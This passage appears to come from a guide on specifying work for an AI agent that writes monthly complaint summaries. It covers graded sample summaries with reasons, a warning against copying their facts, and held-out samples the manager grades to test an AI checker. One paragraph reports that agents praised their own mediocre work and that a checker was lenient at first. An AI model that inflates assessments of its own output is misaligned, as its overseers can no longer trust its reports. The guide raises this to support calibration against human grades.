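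Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much written criteria miss by comparing how well two models predicted people's choices between texts. One model used only the texts' scores on written criteria and automatic checks, and the other learned from the texts themselves. In creative writing and peer review, the criteria missed 34–39% of the preference that the second model could predict. The gap was smaller where experts had picked the best work than where the public had voted, and it tended to be smaller when fewer people judged. One manager's standard may therefore be easier to write down than a crowd's. But the analyst would still have to know what to write, and grading a few real summaries is a good way to find out.

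### Samples near the line, with reasons

The analyst grades the May summary as unacceptable and adds it to the specification with the reasons. Gao and Das found that a model's own plain answers worked about as well as people's unpopular answers when used as the weaker half of a pair, so a failed first attempt is an easy source of weak samples.

> The sample on complaints in May was graded unacceptable, but close. The counts are right and the writing is clear, but nothing links the complaints to a cause, so the manager cannot tell what to change. It would have passed if it had said that most of the late deliveries came from one depot.

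The analyst then finds two older summaries that the manager thought were just good enough. In practice the agent would receive both summaries in full, but one paragraph from each is enough to show the idea.

> **Sample graded acceptable: complaints about the phone line**
>
> Of the 64 complaints about waiting times, 47 concerned calls between 5 and 7 p.m., when only two people are on duty. We cannot tell how many callers gave up without complaining.
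>
> The sample passes because it traces most of the complaints to something the manager can change and states what the records do not show. It only just passes because it does not say whether the evening delays are new.

This sample about warranty claims on sofas is graded acceptable: "The first broken hinge came back in March, six weeks after we changed supplier. By June customers had returned 31, all from the new supplier. Nobody has reported an injury, but a hinge that gives way could cause one." A timeline suits a fault that began on a particular date, but the sample only just passes because the safety risk should come first.

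The three summaries form a triplet in Sadler's sense. The two acceptable summaries differ in topic and structure, but both link complaints to a cause the manager can act on. Without the sofa summary, the agent might conclude that a good summary must include the time of day.

There is fairly strong evidence that graded samples, including those near the boundaries between scores, help a model judge work. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites another study in which GPT-4 came close to human raters on short second-language essays only when it had calibration examples. The claim that graded samples also help an agent write is an inference, supported mainly by the experiment with forum answers.

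The case for varied samples is moderate. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) gave models one ideal example of a sentence that used certain words in a set order. The models followed the instruction better, but their sentences became monotonous. Variety may only give an agent more patterns to copy, though, since the models that copied nonsense words did so even when the words varied. Anthropic recommends varied examples in *Prompting best practices*, and a later version of the guide suggests three to five, but its *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* suggests starting with one and adding more only if needed.

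Graded samples often come with explanations of their scores, but nobody has directly tested the effect of those explanations. When Contractor and Reyes had Claude Fable 5.1 grade essays, they gave it two graded essays with an explanation of each score, which they had also used to train their human graders. Huynh and colleagues found that cutting the samples from between 10 and 18 to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people on two essay tasks and raised it on a third. The samples included explanations only on the two tasks where agreement fell. Huynh and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter more than scores, but the tasks also had different kinds of rubric.

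A few samples will not convey everything. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to imitate ordinary people's writing styles even when given two to ten samples, so the analyst should not expect the agent to pick up the manager's taste in prose from three summaries.

### What the agent must not reuse

The analyst adds a warning about the samples.

> Use the samples only to see how good the summary has to be. Do not reuse their facts, figures, causes or recommendations. Choose a structure that suits this month's complaints.

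Students who read samples picked up facts their own reports did not need, so the risk is real. It is much less certain that the warning works. Baig and colleagues found that telling models to disregard a research question worked less well than hiding it. The analyst has therefore taken the acceptable samples from other topics, and can search each new summary for details carried over from them, such as hinges or evening phone calls.

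The wording of a specification can also cause imitation. The engineer at Anthropic included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria for website designs, and the designs began to look alike. This is one person's observation, but it gives a reason to leave striking phrases out of the notes.

### Draft, compare and revise

The samples go in a separate file, and the instructions say when to open it.

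> Write a complete draft before you open the samples. Then, for each sample, write down what the manager could decide after reading it and whether they could decide as much from your draft. Revise the draft, and keep both versions.

This order has not been tested with agents or students. The written comparison has better support. *Enhancing Procedural Writing Through Personalized Example Retrieval* (2026) cites research showing that learners benefit more from examples when they explain them to themselves. Asking models to analyse pairs of answers before writing also improved their results.

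Comparing work with samples may not be enough, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Anthropic engineer found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would call it mediocre. A separate AI checker was also lenient at first but was easier to correct. The engineer calibrated it with graded examples and detailed score breakdowns. The checker then sent its criticisms back to the agent for 5 to 15 rounds.

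Later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle, so the analyst asks for both versions. In a test with a game-making program, the full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the full system's game worked. For a monthly summary, one round of checking is probably enough.

### Samples held back as a test

The analyst also needs to know whether the agent, or a checker, grades summaries the way the manager does. So the analyst has the manager grade twelve other summaries as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps them out of the agent's files. If the old summaries don't include enough bad ones, the analyst can make some by deleting the causes from good ones. *FinProBench* (2026) tests its rubrics similarly, by checking that they score an expert's work differently from deliberately worsened versions.

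Suppose the checker agrees with the manager on nine of the twelve summaries. Its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 47% to 91%, so this result can't prove that the checker is good, though the test can expose a bad one. The three disagreements are more informative. If the checker passed three summaries that the manager had failed, it is too lenient, and the analyst can add a note or a sample that shows why such work fails. The engineer at Anthropic needed several rounds to correct a checker this way. A summary that the analyst has used to correct the checker is no longer an independent test of it.

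The evidence for testing against human grades is strong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human grades made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. The choice of human grader matters too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. The analyst should have the manager grade the test summaries, because the manager will use the real ones.

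*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* found that agreement depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. Cheng and colleagues ran the same skills with nine combinations of model and agent software. On about 37% of tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. The analyst should therefore repeat the test after changing the model or the specification.

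The manager's standard may change as well. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites research showing that people revise their criteria as they inspect a model's output. After reading June's summary, the manager might decide that each cause also needs an estimated cost. The analyst would then have to regrade the old samples, because a summary that passed in May might now fail.
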